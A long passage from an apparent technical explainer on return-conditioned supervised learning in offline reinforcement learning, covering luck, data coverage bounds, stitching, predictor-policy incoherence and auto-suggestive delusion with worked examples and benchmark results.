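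Codes are not returns, so an engineer can't request a high return directly. The method therefore trains two more networks. One learns which codes are likely from the starting state, and the other predicts the average return for each code. At the start of an episode, the program samples many codes and gives the policy the one with the highest predicted return.

Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's true average return then equals the prediction. The proof compares trajectories in the same way as the one sketched above, and it assumes that the codes reveal nothing about luck, that the data reflect the real environment and that the networks have learned perfectly. Individual episodes may still turn out well or badly. Because the guarantee concerns only the average, the policy also needs no memory when the environment's responses depend only on the current state and action. In the example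 with two turns, the policy may take the wrong combination, but each turn still occurs with the right frequency, so the average reward is correct.

In the simplest test, an agent chose between two slot machines that paid 1 or nothing. In one setting, the good machine paid 90 percent of the time but accounted for only 10 percent of the recorded plays, while the bad one paid 10 percent of the time and accounted for the rest. Each machine therefore produced half of the recorded wins. A policy conditioned on winning chooses each machine half the time and wins 50 percent of its plays, compared with 18 percent in the data and 90 percent for always playing the good machine. Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result in this setting and in others with less extreme odds. Cloning only the winning plays did no better than return conditioning, because the two should define the same policy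 here.

A second test used FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses ice and may slip sideways. The data came from a trained agent whose actions the researchers sometimes replaced with random ones. With random actions 30 percent of the time, the decision transformer and Dichotomy of Control did about equally well. At 50 percent, Dichotomy of Control did better at every level of slipperiness. At 70 percent, the decision transformer did little better than imitating all the data, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well. Dichotomy of Control also generally beat the decision transformer on simulated robots with noise added to their actions, most clearly on the harder ones. Its advantage is therefore largest when the data contain many poor actions, because there are then more poor actions that can look good through luck.

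The method needs more estimates than ESPER does, including a value function over codes. It learns this function from whole recorded returns, so it also avoids dynamic programming. But it then picks the code with the highest predicted return from many candidates, which favors codes whose returns the network overestimates. The guarantee assumes perfect learning, which rules out such errors, but a real system has to keep them small.

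### Conditioning on advantage

A more direct repair replaces the return with the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action does on average than the policy's usual behavior in the same state. In the gambling game, the usual behavior loses 2.17 on average, so the large gamble has an advantage of −2.83, the small gamble −0.33 and the safe action 3.17. A win and a loss on the same gamble receive the same label, so conditioning on an advantage of 3.17 selects only the safe action.

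*ACT*, by Gao, Wu and colleagues, trains a transformer this way. It first learns two value functions from the data, one for states and one for actions in states. It then labels each recorded action with its estimated advantage and trains the transformer to predict actions from the history and the label. Another network estimates the highest advantage available in each state. When the agent acts, the transformer receives that estimate as its label, so the engineer doesn't have to choose a target return.

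The choice of advantage estimate determines how much luck remains. The simplest estimate subtracts the state's value from the action's value, both of which average over later chance events. These values can be hard to learn when rewards are rare, so Gao and colleagues also offer an estimate that uses rewards from the recorded trajectory. At one extreme of its setting, this estimate becomes the recorded return minus the state's value, which brings back all the luck.

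Luck can also enter through the value functions. Another setting controls whether a state's value reflects average results or leans towards the best results in the data. Leaning towards the best is meant to credit the state with the best recorded action. In Gao and colleagues' formula, however, a state's value is trained on the reward received and the value of the next state reached, so lucky results can raise it as well as good actions. In the gambling game, an extreme setting would push the starting state's value towards 5, although the best policy earns only 1. The three actions would keep their ranking, because their advantages would all fall equally. But in a longer task, an earlier action that led to this game would be valued far too highly. The middle setting, which gives a plain average, avoids this problem.

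Of the three repairs, ACT depends most on the value estimates that return conditioning was meant to avoid. It learns these values by dynamic programming, so each estimate relies on other estimates and errors can spread between them. Its updates use only actions found in the data, which removes one major source of error. Gao and colleagues report that ACT clearly outperformed earlier sequence models and roughly matched the leading value-based methods in tests that included stochastic ones. If the action values were perfectly reliable, an engineer could skip the conditioning and choose the highest-valued action. Because they are imperfect, training the transformer to reproduce recorded actions still helps keep the agent close to behavior that the data cover.

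### A pricing test with random demand

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests unrepaired return conditioning on a stochastic business problem. A shop has 20 periods to sell 30 perishable items. In each period it sets one of ten prices, and the number of buyers is random, with an average that depends on the price and on changing market conditions. Each unsold item costs the shop 2 dollars. The methods learned from 500 episodes of a sensible but imperfect pricing policy.

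With return conditioning, RvS, the small feed-forward network, earned 97.0 percent of the best possible average return, and the decision transformer earned 96.3 percent. Plain behaviour cloning earned 96.8 percent, and conservative Q-learning earned 92.6 percent. RvS's lead over behaviour cloning was smaller than the statistical uncertainty, and the decision transformer scored slightly lower than behaviour cloning, although the survey's discussion describes both as improvements. Most of the performance therefore came from imitating a good pricing policy.

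The test also used a modest target return of about 184, a little less than behaviour cloning achieved without any target. It did not test a return that only luck can produce, the case that Paster and colleagues illustrate with their large gamble.

When 90 percent of the recorded prices were random, both return-conditioned methods fell to 86 percent of the best possible return. Behavior cloning stayed between 95 and 97 percent, because the sensible price was still the most common one in each market condition. Conservative Q-learning stayed near 92 percent. The survey attributes the fall to a shortage of recorded behavior that could guide the policy at the requested return. Lucky demand may also have contributed, since an episode of random pricing can reach a high return when many customers happen to buy. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

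## What the data must contain for conditioning to recover the best policy

The pricing test could not separate the effect of luck from that of a shortage of good records. A theorem by Brandfonbrener and colleagues accounts for both by bounding how far a conditioned policy can fall short of the requested return. The bound depends on how random the environment is and how rare that return is in the data.

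### The bound

Suppose an episode lasts H steps and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. *Return coverage*: from every starting state, the behaviour policy earns exactly the requested return with probability at least α.
2. *Near determinism*: every action in every state has a usual result, and the reward or next state departs from it with probability at most ε.
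3. *Consistency*: the target falls by each reward the agent receives, as it does in a decision transformer.

A perfect predictor conditioned on the requested return then satisfies

requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

The factor H² arises because a departure can happen at any of the H steps and can lose the whole return, which is at most H. The factor 1/α arises because conditioning selects the records that earned the requested return. If there are very few of these, lucky departures may account for most of them, even though departures affect few records overall. With 10 steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With α = 0.01, the bound rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum return.

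The role of consistency is easiest to see in a fully deterministic environment. At each step, the conditioning formula multiplies an action's probability in the data by the chance of earning the target after that action, then divides by the chance of earning it from the current state. If the target falls by the reward just received, the chance of earning it after an action equals the chance of earning the new target from the next state. Over a whole episode, each multiplication then cancels the next division, so action sequences that miss the target get probability zero and those that reach it keep their relative frequencies from the data.

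So when ε is zero and the data contain the highest return possible from the starting state, conditioning on that return gives an optimal policy. But the engineer has to know the return in advance, which dynamic programming does not require.

### A sure payment against a long shot

Conditioning can go badly wrong when ε is small but not zero, even with a single choice between two options. The first option always gives a return of 1 − ε. The second gives a return of 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The behaviour policy takes each option half the time.

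With ε = 0.01, the sure option pays 0.99 and the long shot pays an average of 0.01. Only the long shot ever pays 1, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 always takes it. The environment still counts as nearly deterministic, because the long shot almost always pays nothing. Coverage fails, however, because only 0.5 percent of the recorded plays paid 1. The bound is therefore 0.01 × (200 + 2), or about 2, which is more than the game can pay.

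If the engineer requests 0.99 instead, half the records match, the bound falls to 0.04, and the model always takes the sure payment. Lowering the request by 0.01 raises the average result by 0.98. But a better request doesn't always exist. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give a game with returns of only 0 and 1 in which every possible target leaves a large loss.

The theorem counts only exact matches in return, which suits game scores better than a robot's rewards, where a return of 73.2 may never recur. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to continuous returns and finite data. Under their assumptions, the gap between the requested and achieved return is a small bias plus a random error proportional to H²/√n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. Four times as much data halves the random error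 but leaves the bias unchanged. Their plots also show that some trained transformers given separate targets for reward and safety cost exceeded the permitted cost, while others stayed needlessly far below it.

### When good episodes are too rare to learn from

In a deterministic environment the bound is zero however small α is, but it applies only to a perfect predictor. For a policy learned from N episodes, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a second bound, in which the loss from limited data grows with H²/α and shrinks with the fourth root of N, so halving that loss can take 16 times as many episodes. The loss also grows if the conditioned policy visits states that the behaviour policy rarely reached.

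Return coverage can be extremely small even in a deterministic environment. In their four-state example, an agent's first move leads to either a rich room or a poor room. In the rich room, a correct move earns 1 point, but the behaviour policy makes it only 10 percent of the time. In the poor room, a correct move earns half a point, and the behaviour policy makes it half the time. After a wrong move in either room, the agent earns nothing more.

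An agent that always makes the right move does better in the rich room. Yet most of the episodes that earned 3 points went through the poor room, because six right moves in a row happen there 1 time in 64, while three right moves in a row happen in the rich room 1 time in 1,000. Conditioning on 3 points therefore favors the poor room. Higher targets favor it even more, until they pass H/2, the most the poor room can yield.

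Only a target return above H/2 leads the agent to the rich room, and collecting one example of such a return takes on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes, or 10 billion for episodes of 20 steps.

Dynamic programming needs far less from the data than conditioning does. In 1,000 episodes, about 500 enter the rich room and about 50 make a right move there. Those 50 are enough for it to learn that the move earns a point and that the agent can then make it again. Working backwards from the last step, it adds up the value of repeating the move, even though no agent in the data did so for long.

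### Stitching two trips together

The same reliance on whole trajectories prevents *stitching*, which means combining good parts of different mediocre trajectories into a better policy. Suppose a courier's records contain three kinds of trip:

- depot → crossroads → harbor, 0 points
- depot → park → harbor, 0 points
- station → crossroads → school, 1 point

Half of the trips from the depot are of the first kind and half are of the second. A courier starting at the depot should go to the crossroads and then to the school, but no recorded trip followed that route.

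Dynamic programming finds the route in two steps. The turn towards the school earns 1 point, so the crossroads is worth 1. Going from the depot to the crossroads is therefore also worth 1, and going to the park is worth 0.

Conditioning on a return of 1 from the depot is undefined, because no trip from there earned a point. Conditioning on 0 sends the courier to the crossroads half the time and then always on to the harbor. An engineer could request 0 at the depot and 1 at the crossroads, which breaks the consistency rule but gets the courier to the school half the time. This fails for a model that conditions on the whole history, because no courier who came from the depot turned towards the school.

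This map follows an example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who also tested whether a neural network could overcome the problem by generalizing. They built a course in which some recorded trajectories led upwards from the start and others led from the left side to the goal. RvS, the small network without memory, did almost as well as dynamic programming, while the decision transformer failed completely. But when they added trajectories that led from the start in the wrong direction, RvS failed too. It had apparently been copying the most common first move, which happened to be right in the easier version.

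### Point masses and mazes

In another experiment, Brandfonbrener and colleagues varied return coverage while keeping the movements the same. A point moved across a plane with a goal at its center, and the data were 100 random walks of 400 steps that drifted towards the top right. In the hardest version, the reward was 1 for each step in the goal and -1 for each step in a ring around it. A random walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so positive returns were very rare, and neither RvS nor the decision transformer learned to achieve one. Both did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, though not as well as implicit Q-learning, a dynamic programming method that learns values only from recorded actions.

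The largest gap on the standard D4RL benchmark is in the robot mazes, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal and the recorded trajectories often cover only parts of the route. The decision transformer's scores come from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) and, for the large maze, *IDQL* (2023). The last column gives scores for a recent value-based method from *ReBRAC-v2* (2026), tested on a later version of the data.

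| Maze | Decision transformer | Cloning the best 10% | Implicit Q-learning | ReBRAC-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 59.2 | 62.8 | 87.5 | 99.3 |
| Medium | 0.0 | 5.4 | 71.2 | 90.8 |
| Large | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 83.4 |

The mazes have deterministic dynamics, so luck can't explain the zeros. Stitching probably explains much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. Without any dynamic programming, Emmons and colleagues' network did about twice as well in the mazes when conditioned on the goal's location, which, unlike a return of 1, specifies where to go.

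Conditioning compares better with Q-learning when the dataset is small but good. On 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* reports scores of 78.4 for the decision transformer and 72.5 for conservative Q-learning. But plain imitation scored 85.7, so the return target may have contributed nothing.

Researchers usually credit stitching to dynamic programming, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still lists poor stitching as a weakness of return-conditioned models. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) found that methods with and without dynamic programming differ less sharply in their ability to stitch. They trained agents to move boxes on a grid, using either dynamic programming or values learned directly from complete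 returns.

In one task, agents practiced moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid and then had to move them diagonally. Dynamic programming was nearly perfect with one box but fell to 0 percent with four, while the other methods did badly even with one. In a second task, agents practiced moving two boxes with a third already in place, then had to move all three. Most of the methods without dynamic programming did this well, and larger networks narrowed the gap further. This result shows that a network can combine experiences by generalizing between them, but it doesn't show that a decision transformer can stitch, because these agents gathered their own data and chose actions by estimated value.

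### Choosing a new target in every state

In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) respond to the stitching problem by dropping consistency. Their method, R²CSL, conditions on the highest return-to-go recorded from the current state. At the depot, that return is 0, so the courier goes to the crossroads half the time. At the crossroads, it is 1, so the courier turns towards the school.

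To fix the first choice as well, they relabel the records. The program works backwards through each trajectory and replaces a return-to-go with the reward plus the best return-to-go recorded from the next state, if that is higher. The move from the depot to the crossroads is now labelled 1, and the courier always reaches the school. In a deterministic environment, H − 1 passes of relabelling are enough to find the best policy that uses only recorded actions. Liu, Yang and colleagues present this as an extension of return conditioning, but passing the best value of the next state backwards is also the central step of dynamic programming.

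The method assumes that the best return from each state is common enough in the data to learn from. It also depends on determinism more than one of its theorems suggests. Under that theorem, choosing the best recorded return in every state does at least as well as any consistent target, in any environment. But the proof relies on the result for ε = 0, and the earlier gambling game is a counterexample because a target of 5, the best recorded return there, does far worse than a target of 1. Liu, Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that stochastic environments remain an open problem.

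With many possible states, a network has to estimate the best recorded return. It is trained to predict a high percentile of the returns, and that percentile must be higher when good trajectories are rarer. In a small maze where 10 percent of trajectories reached the goal, the 95th percentile worked and the 85th failed. When 1 percent reached the goal, the 99th percentile was needed.

On nine locomotion datasets, the method raised RvS's average score to 66.9, from 58.2 with the best of three fixed targets. The medium robot mazes remained almost unsolved, with scores below 4 even when the method used a transformer. Adding a learned Q-function raised the score to about 50 on the medium maze where it was tested, so most of the improvement there came from dynamic programming.

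### Requests outside the data

R²CSL is designed to keep its targets within the recorded range, but engineers often choose targets beyond it. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes it as general practice to start a decision transformer with a target above the theoretical maximum in order to prompt higher rewards. With such a target, return coverage is zero and the conditioning formula is undefined, because it would require dividing by zero.

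Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that performance typically rises with the target return until about the best return in the data, and can then drop sharply. When they requested expert returns on the running robot HalfCheetah, RvS scored 16.2 with the medium data and −0.4 with the medium-replay data, while the decision transformer scored 42.5 and 34.5, respectively.

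They suspected that the transformer was more stable because its attention could ignore an unfamiliar target return. To test this, they merged each return with the state into a single token, so that the network could not attend to one without the other. The modified transformer followed the target more closely, but its performance also deteriorated when the target was too high. The original transformer was therefore more stable because it disregarded the target.

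The repair gives high-return trajectories more weight in training. It also takes the top 5 percent of trajectories and raises their return labels above any return in the data, while keeping the recorded actions as training targets. The network learns to choose similar actions whether the requested return is the best in the data or higher. RvS's two HalfCheetah scores rose to 42.2 and 40.4, and its average over nine datasets rose from 64.6 to 76.5, compared with 80.6 for conservative Q-learning.

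### Why exact conditioning is hard to compute

Even a predictor that has learned its data perfectly may be hard to condition on a rare outcome. A language model directly gives the probability of the next token, but computing the probability that a text will eventually succeed requires a sum over every possible continuation. With only two choices per step, 30 steps produce more than a billion continuations. Sampling continuations and keeping the successes avoids the sum, but if one in a million succeeds, finding each success takes about a million samples.

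In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove that a general shortcut is unlikely, even for a condition as simple as "the text has exactly this length". They construct a model that first writes a random true-or-false value for each variable in a logical formula. If the values satisfy the formula, the text ends there; otherwise the model writes one more symbol before ending. For a formula with three variables and five solutions, the text ends early with probability 5/8. Computing that probability exactly therefore means counting the formula's solutions, and nobody knows an efficient general way to do that. Each single prediction is easy, though, because it only requires checking one set of values.

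A sequence model can easily condition on the beginning of a text, because it just continues from there. A decision transformer places the return before the action, so the future outcome becomes part of the input. The network no longer has to sum over possible futures, but it has to learn from examples what each return implies, and it sees few examples of rare returns. Its predictions are therefore approximate, and their quality depends on how well the training data covers the returns.

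A model can predict returns well and still fail to select good actions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *A Tractable Inference Perspective of Offline RL*. They scored each chosen action by where its expected return ranked among the returns possible from the same state, with 1 as the best score. Decision transformers and Trajectory Transformers averaged only about 0.7 in most settings, although the Trajectory Transformer's predicted returns tracked the actual ones well.

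Trifle approximates a sampler that draws from the behaviour policy's actions but keeps only those whose expected return passes a threshold. Such a sampler is a quantilizer, and it avoids rewarding luck because it selects on expected return. The Trifle paper proves that exact sampling is intractable in general, even in a very simple model of actions and returns. Trifle instead builds an action one component at a time. A second model estimates the probability of a high return given the components chosen so far, and Trifle favours components that raise it. This second model is designed to make such probabilities easy to compute. Adding Trifle to the Trajectory Transformer increased its average score on nine locomotion datasets from 78.9 to 83.1.

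## How a conditioned predictor misjudges its own later actions and its own knowledge

Even with unlimited data and exact conditional probabilities, a conditioned predictor makes two errors when its predictions are used as actions. First, it chooses each action as if the agents in the data would make the later choices, even though it will make them itself. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. Second, it treats its own past actions as evidence about facts that only the recorded agents knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this *auto-suggestive delusion*. Both errors can occur in a deterministic environment.

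### A game of three cards

Douglas and colleagues illustrate incoherence with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who opens with a heart wins half the time, whatever the next two cards are. Every other sequence loses.

Suppose the data contain 800 games by players who chose every card at random. Of the 400 who opened with a diamond, only the 100 who then chose two more diamonds won. Of the 400 who opened with a heart, 200 won. Diamond openings account for 100 of the 300 wins, so the conditioned policy opens with a diamond a third of the time.

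| Opening card | Random players then win | Conditioned policy opens this way | Conditioned policy then wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 25% | 33% | 100% |
| Heart | 50% | 67% | 50% |

The conditioned policy never loses after opening with a diamond, because every recorded winner who opened that way went on to play two more diamonds. Even so, it usually opens with a heart. It wins two thirds of its games, while the random players win three eighths and a player who always chooses diamonds wins every game. If the policy took the most probable card every time, it would always open with a heart and win only half its games.

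The problem gets worse as the winning plan gets longer. If the game lasted ten rounds and needed ten diamonds, the conditioned policy would open with a diamond only once in 257 games and win barely more than half the time. Douglas and colleagues conclude that such agents will sometimes avoid, for no good reason, strategies that require several good moves in a row.

Adding experts to the data doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that, of 100 players, 10 experts always play diamonds, 50 players open with a diamond and then switch to hearts, and 40 open with a heart. Players who open with a diamond win 10 games and those who open with a heart win 20, so the conditioned policy again opens with a diamond a third of the time. Most players who open with a diamond are weak, even though the best players also open with one.

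### Whose later choices count

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) attributes the error to a confusion about who makes the later choices. The model estimates which action leads to success if those choices follow the data, but an agent needs to know which action leads to success if they follow the conditioned policy itself. For an opening diamond, the chance of winning is 1/4 if random players make the later choices and 1 if the conditioned policy does. The 1/4 is already accurate for random players, so predicting them better won't correct the error.

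A commenter on *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* similarly argues that decision transformers, which choose one move at a time, may be systematically wrong about what they will do later.

Karwowski and Douglas also give an example in which every move has a fixed result. A runner chooses between a ridge trail and a forest trail, and each trail forks. One ridge branch leads quickly to the finish, and the other ends in a chasm. Both forest branches reach the finish slowly, which counts as a success with probability 3/4. If the recorded runners chose at random, the conditioned policy takes the ridge only 40 percent of the time, although it would never turn towards the chasm. It succeeds 85 percent of the time, while a runner who takes the quick ridge branch always succeeds.

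The 3/4 could also be a score, which would make the race fully deterministic. The graded update studied by Brun and Sun would still choose the ridge 40 percent of the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem implies that a decision transformer with a target of exactly 1 would always choose the ridge, because only the fast finish earns that score. Incoherence lowers performance when second-best actions can also count as successes, by chance or through partial credit.

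Karwowski and Douglas connect the confusion to a finding by Laidlaw and colleagues that deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed where the actions that work best under random play are also the best under optimal play. In 140 small, randomly chosen decision problems, the conditioned policy's incoherence correlated at 0.40 with how often those two sets of actions differed. The correlation is modest, and the largest problem had only 122 states, but the result suggests that the card game is not just a contrived exception.

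### Measuring incoherence

Douglas and colleagues' 2024 measure compares a policy π with the policy obtained by conditioning π on success:

incoherence(π) = sum over states of KL(π conditioned on success ‖ π)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The formula therefore measures how much another round of conditioning would change the policy. In the card game, another round would raise the conditioned policy's chance of opening with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, which contributes about 0.06 to the sum.

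This measure has trouble separating a policy that misjudges its later choices from one that judges them correctly but still takes weaker actions. Suppose a policy opens with a diamond two thirds of the time and a heart otherwise. After a diamond, it always plays two more and wins every game. After a heart, it wins half. It chooses each opening in proportion to how often it wins from there, so its choices reflect its own later play. But conditioning it on success would raise the chance of a diamond to 4/5, so the policy counts as incoherent under the 2024 measure.

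Karwowski and Douglas therefore evaluate each action on the assumption that π makes the later choices too. They define

Q(state, action) = log P(success | state, action, later actions from π)

and compare π with a reference policy that chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q/δ). The *temperature* δ determines how strongly the reference policy favors better actions. At δ = 1, it chooses each action in proportion to its chance of success, and as δ approaches zero, it almost always takes the best one. The refined measure is

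incoherence(π) = sum over steps of the average KL(π ‖ reference policy)

where the average covers the states that π actually reaches. The definition also allows other reference policies, provided that they never give a better action a lower probability than a worse one.

At δ = 1, the policy that opens with a diamond two thirds of the time has zero incoherence. The policy obtained by conditioning the random players on success has an incoherence of 0.23. No temperature reduces this to zero, because the policy gives the heart a higher probability even though its own play makes the diamond a certain win. Karwowski and Douglas use the mountain race to show that conditioning on success can produce a policy that is incoherent at every temperature.

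A coherent policy need not be optimal. The coherent policy that opens with a diamond two thirds of the time wins only five games in six. Always playing diamonds is optimal, but at δ = 1 it scores 0.41, because the reference policy would open with a heart a third of the time.

Lowering the temperature doesn't close the gap either, because a player can be coherent at every temperature and still win only half the time. One such player always opens with a heart, and would follow an opening diamond with a heart. Given that reply, an opening diamond is certain to lose, so opening with a heart is the right choice. The bad reply never affects the measure because the player never opens with a diamond.

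### The trader's missing information

Incoherence arises when the predictor makes a wrong assumption about its own later choices. In auto-suggestive delusion, the predictor instead infers something wrong about the past, which happens when the recorded agents knew something that the records omit.

Douglas and colleagues describe an expert trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall. The expert buys before a rise and sells before a fall, so every trade makes a profit. The records include the trades and the profits but not how the expert knew what to do. If rises and falls are equally common, half the records read "buy, profit" and the other half "sell, profit".

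A model trained on these records correctly predicts that the expert will buy half the time and will profit either way. When the model trades in the expert's place, it also buys half the time, but its purchases are unrelated to where the stock is going. It predicts a profit on every trade but makes money on only half of them. Conditioning on a profit changes nothing, because both actions always made a profit in the data.

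Without the expert's information, no trader could do better than chance on the first trade. The model's false certainty causes harm after that trade, because once the model has bought the stock, it will imitate an expert who had good reason to buy it, perhaps by borrowing money to buy more.

Douglas and colleagues measure delusion by the KL divergence between the expert's actions given the hidden fact and the model's predicted actions without it. For the trader, this is log 2, or about 0.69. It would be zero if the expert's choices did not depend on the hidden fact.

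### Observing an action and performing it

Seeing the expert buy is good evidence that the stock will rise. By Bayes' rule,

P(rise | buy) = P(buy | rise) × P(rise) ÷ P(buy) = 1 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1

The inference works because the expert's knowledge of the rise caused the purchase. When the model decides to buy, its choice does not depend on the coming rise, so the purchase provides no evidence of one. Researchers in causal inference write an action performed in this way as do(buy), and call it an *intervention*:

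P(rise | do(buy)) = P(rise) = 0.5

The chance of a profit is therefore also 0.5. The stock's direction is a *confounder*, a hidden cause of both the expert's action and its result. An agent can still learn about the confounder from the results of its actions. If it buys and loses money, it can conclude that the stock fell.

Ortega and colleagues use five slot machines to show how the mistake compounds over time. The best machine pays 75 percent of the time and each of the others pays 25 percent. An expert who knows which machine is best chooses it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. A model imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best.

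Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. This result is three times as likely if machine 1 is the best as if machine 3 is, so the odds favoring machine 3 over machine 1 should fall to a third. But an expert would choose machine 3 six times as often if machine 3 were the best as if machine 1 were. A model that treats its own choice as the expert's also multiplies the odds by six. The odds therefore double after a failure, which makes the model more likely to choose machine 3 again.

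In three sample runs of 20 plays each, the model that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine in two of them. A model that learned only from the results finished on the best machine in all three.

The difference between observing an action and performing it disappears when the model can see everything that influenced the expert. It can also be small if what the model sees nearly reveals the missing fact. A trading model that could read the expert's news feed would have much less to infer from the expert's purchases.

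### The same pattern in text

The text a language model has already written is a record of its own actions. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so as the model continues writing, it treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper. Ortega and colleagues point out that a user's words are observations while the model's own words are interventions, so the model may need to treat the same word differently depending on who wrote it.

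Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a list of words with assigned numbers, then named one word per turn and had the models keep a running total. They also rewrote the models' earlier answers to include a chosen proportion of errors. An answer counted as correct if it added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

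The models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. This was also true of models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after an error-free history. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

This experiment does not directly test auto-suggestive delusion, because the models had all the information they needed. The earlier errors could suggest that the text came from someone who makes mistakes, and a good predictor of text would then continue with more mistakes. This is closer to the card game, where an opening diamond suggests a weak player. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted the reasoning models from continuing the text to completing the task. They also note that these models did not see their reasoning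 from earlier turns, which may have reduced the influence of the errors.

### Training with an expert present

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is *counterfactual teaching*, in which an expert corrects the model while the model acts:

1. The program chooses a hidden fact, such as the stock's direction, and reveals it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model predicts the expert's action and samples its own action from that prediction.
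3. The expert reveals what it would have done, and training raises the probability that the model gave to that action.
4. The environment responds to the model's action, and the model also learns to predict the response. The next round continues from there.

The model chose its earlier actions without knowing the hidden fact, so they carry no information about it beyond what the model had already observed. In training, the model therefore learns to rely on the results of those actions. For example, if a stock keeps moving in the same direction and the model loses money by buying, the expert will sell in the next round, so the model learns to switch after a loss. The model could not have learned this from the expert's own records, because the expert never bought a falling stock.

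The resulting policy is equivalent to *Thompson sampling*, a standard method for learning by trial and error. The agent picks a possible hidden fact in proportion to its probability given the results so far, and acts as the expert would if that fact were true. Under broad conditions, its behavior converges to the expert's.

The remedy requires an environment where the model can act and an expert who knows the hidden fact and can advise in situations the model has created. It resembles DAgger, an earlier method in which an expert labels the states a learner reaches. DAgger addresses errors in unfamiliar states. Those errors matter less as the learner's predictions improve, but auto-suggestive delusion remains even when the predictions are perfect.

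A fixed dataset generally cannot replace the expert. Suppose the model buys at a point where the recorded expert sold. The record doesn't show what would have happened after a purchase. Another record that begins with a purchase may come from a day when the stock was rising, so the program can't just continue from that record. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem remains even if the data contain every possible sequence of actions and results.

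Extra assumptions about the hidden facts can make imitation possible. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) uses a causal diagram of what influences what to give a criterion for whether a learner can imitate an expert who has different information. The criterion is necessary and sufficient when the learner has only the diagram and the demonstrations. The paper also shows that imitation may still be feasible when the criterion fails, if the learner can exploit numerical details of the expert's trajectories.

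*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates facts that only the expert sees from noise that nobody sees. In its airline example, the experts who set ticket prices know about seasonal demand but not current fluctuations in operating costs, and neither appears in the data. The paper's method removes the effect of the noise using only recorded demonstrations. It assumes that the noise is added to the expert's intended action and that its influence ends after a known number of steps.

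The method can only use the history to make the best guess about the expert's private knowledge. It learns to make that guess from histories in which the expert chose the actions, so the learner could still mistake its own actions for the expert's when it starts choosing them.

### When an agent's own action is evidence

An agent is sometimes right to treat its own action as evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an AI agent. Whatever the other does, each copy does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Since the copies reason in the same way, one copy's decision to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate too.

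*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action associated with the best expected outcome, whether or not the action causes it, which here means cooperating. *Causal decision theory* considers only an action's effects, and it recommends defecting because neither copy can influence the other. Meulemans and colleagues defend evidential reasoning for agents that include themselves in their model of the world. They argue that similar agents are common, since many AI agents may come from the same base model.

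This does not justify the trader model's confidence. The two copies make similar decisions because they run the same program, and they still run it when they act. But buying predicted a rising stock only because of what the expert knew, so that connection disappears when the model chooses instead. Even an evidential decision theorist would expect a profit only half the time after learning that the model had made the choice.

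### Comparison with luck

Luck, incoherence and delusion all involve a pattern in the recorded successes that changes when the model acts, but the model gets something different wrong in each. More data of the same kind or a larger model can help when successful records are scarce, but neither reduces these three problems.

| Source of failure | What the model gets wrong | More of the same data or a larger model |
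|---|---|---|
| Luck | How the environment will respond | No cure |
| Predictor-policy incoherence | Who will make the later choices | No cure |
| Auto-suggestive delusion | Why it took its earlier actions | No cure |
| Too few successful records | Estimates based on rare examples | More data helps, sometimes at enormous cost |

Different data can help. Records of better players would make an opening diamond look more promising, and records that included the trader's information would remove the confounder.

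The distinction between luck and delusion depends partly on when the chance event occurs. Ortega and colleagues treat choosing a target return as an action. Conditioning on a courier's high return raises the predicted probability of light traffic, even though an engineer's decision to request that return provides no evidence about the traffic.

Removing luck can make incoherence worse. In the card game, random players win three eighths of the time, so for them opening with a diamond has an advantage of −1/8 and opening with a heart has an advantage of +1/8. A policy conditioned on the higher advantage always opens with a heart and wins half its games, fewer than it would with ordinary conditioning on success. ESPER's ideal labels would avoid this by grouping whole sequences of actions. Three diamonds would have an average return of 1, and conditioning on a return of 1 would select exactly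 that sequence. But even those labels would not help the trader, because every recorded purchase and sale made a profit.

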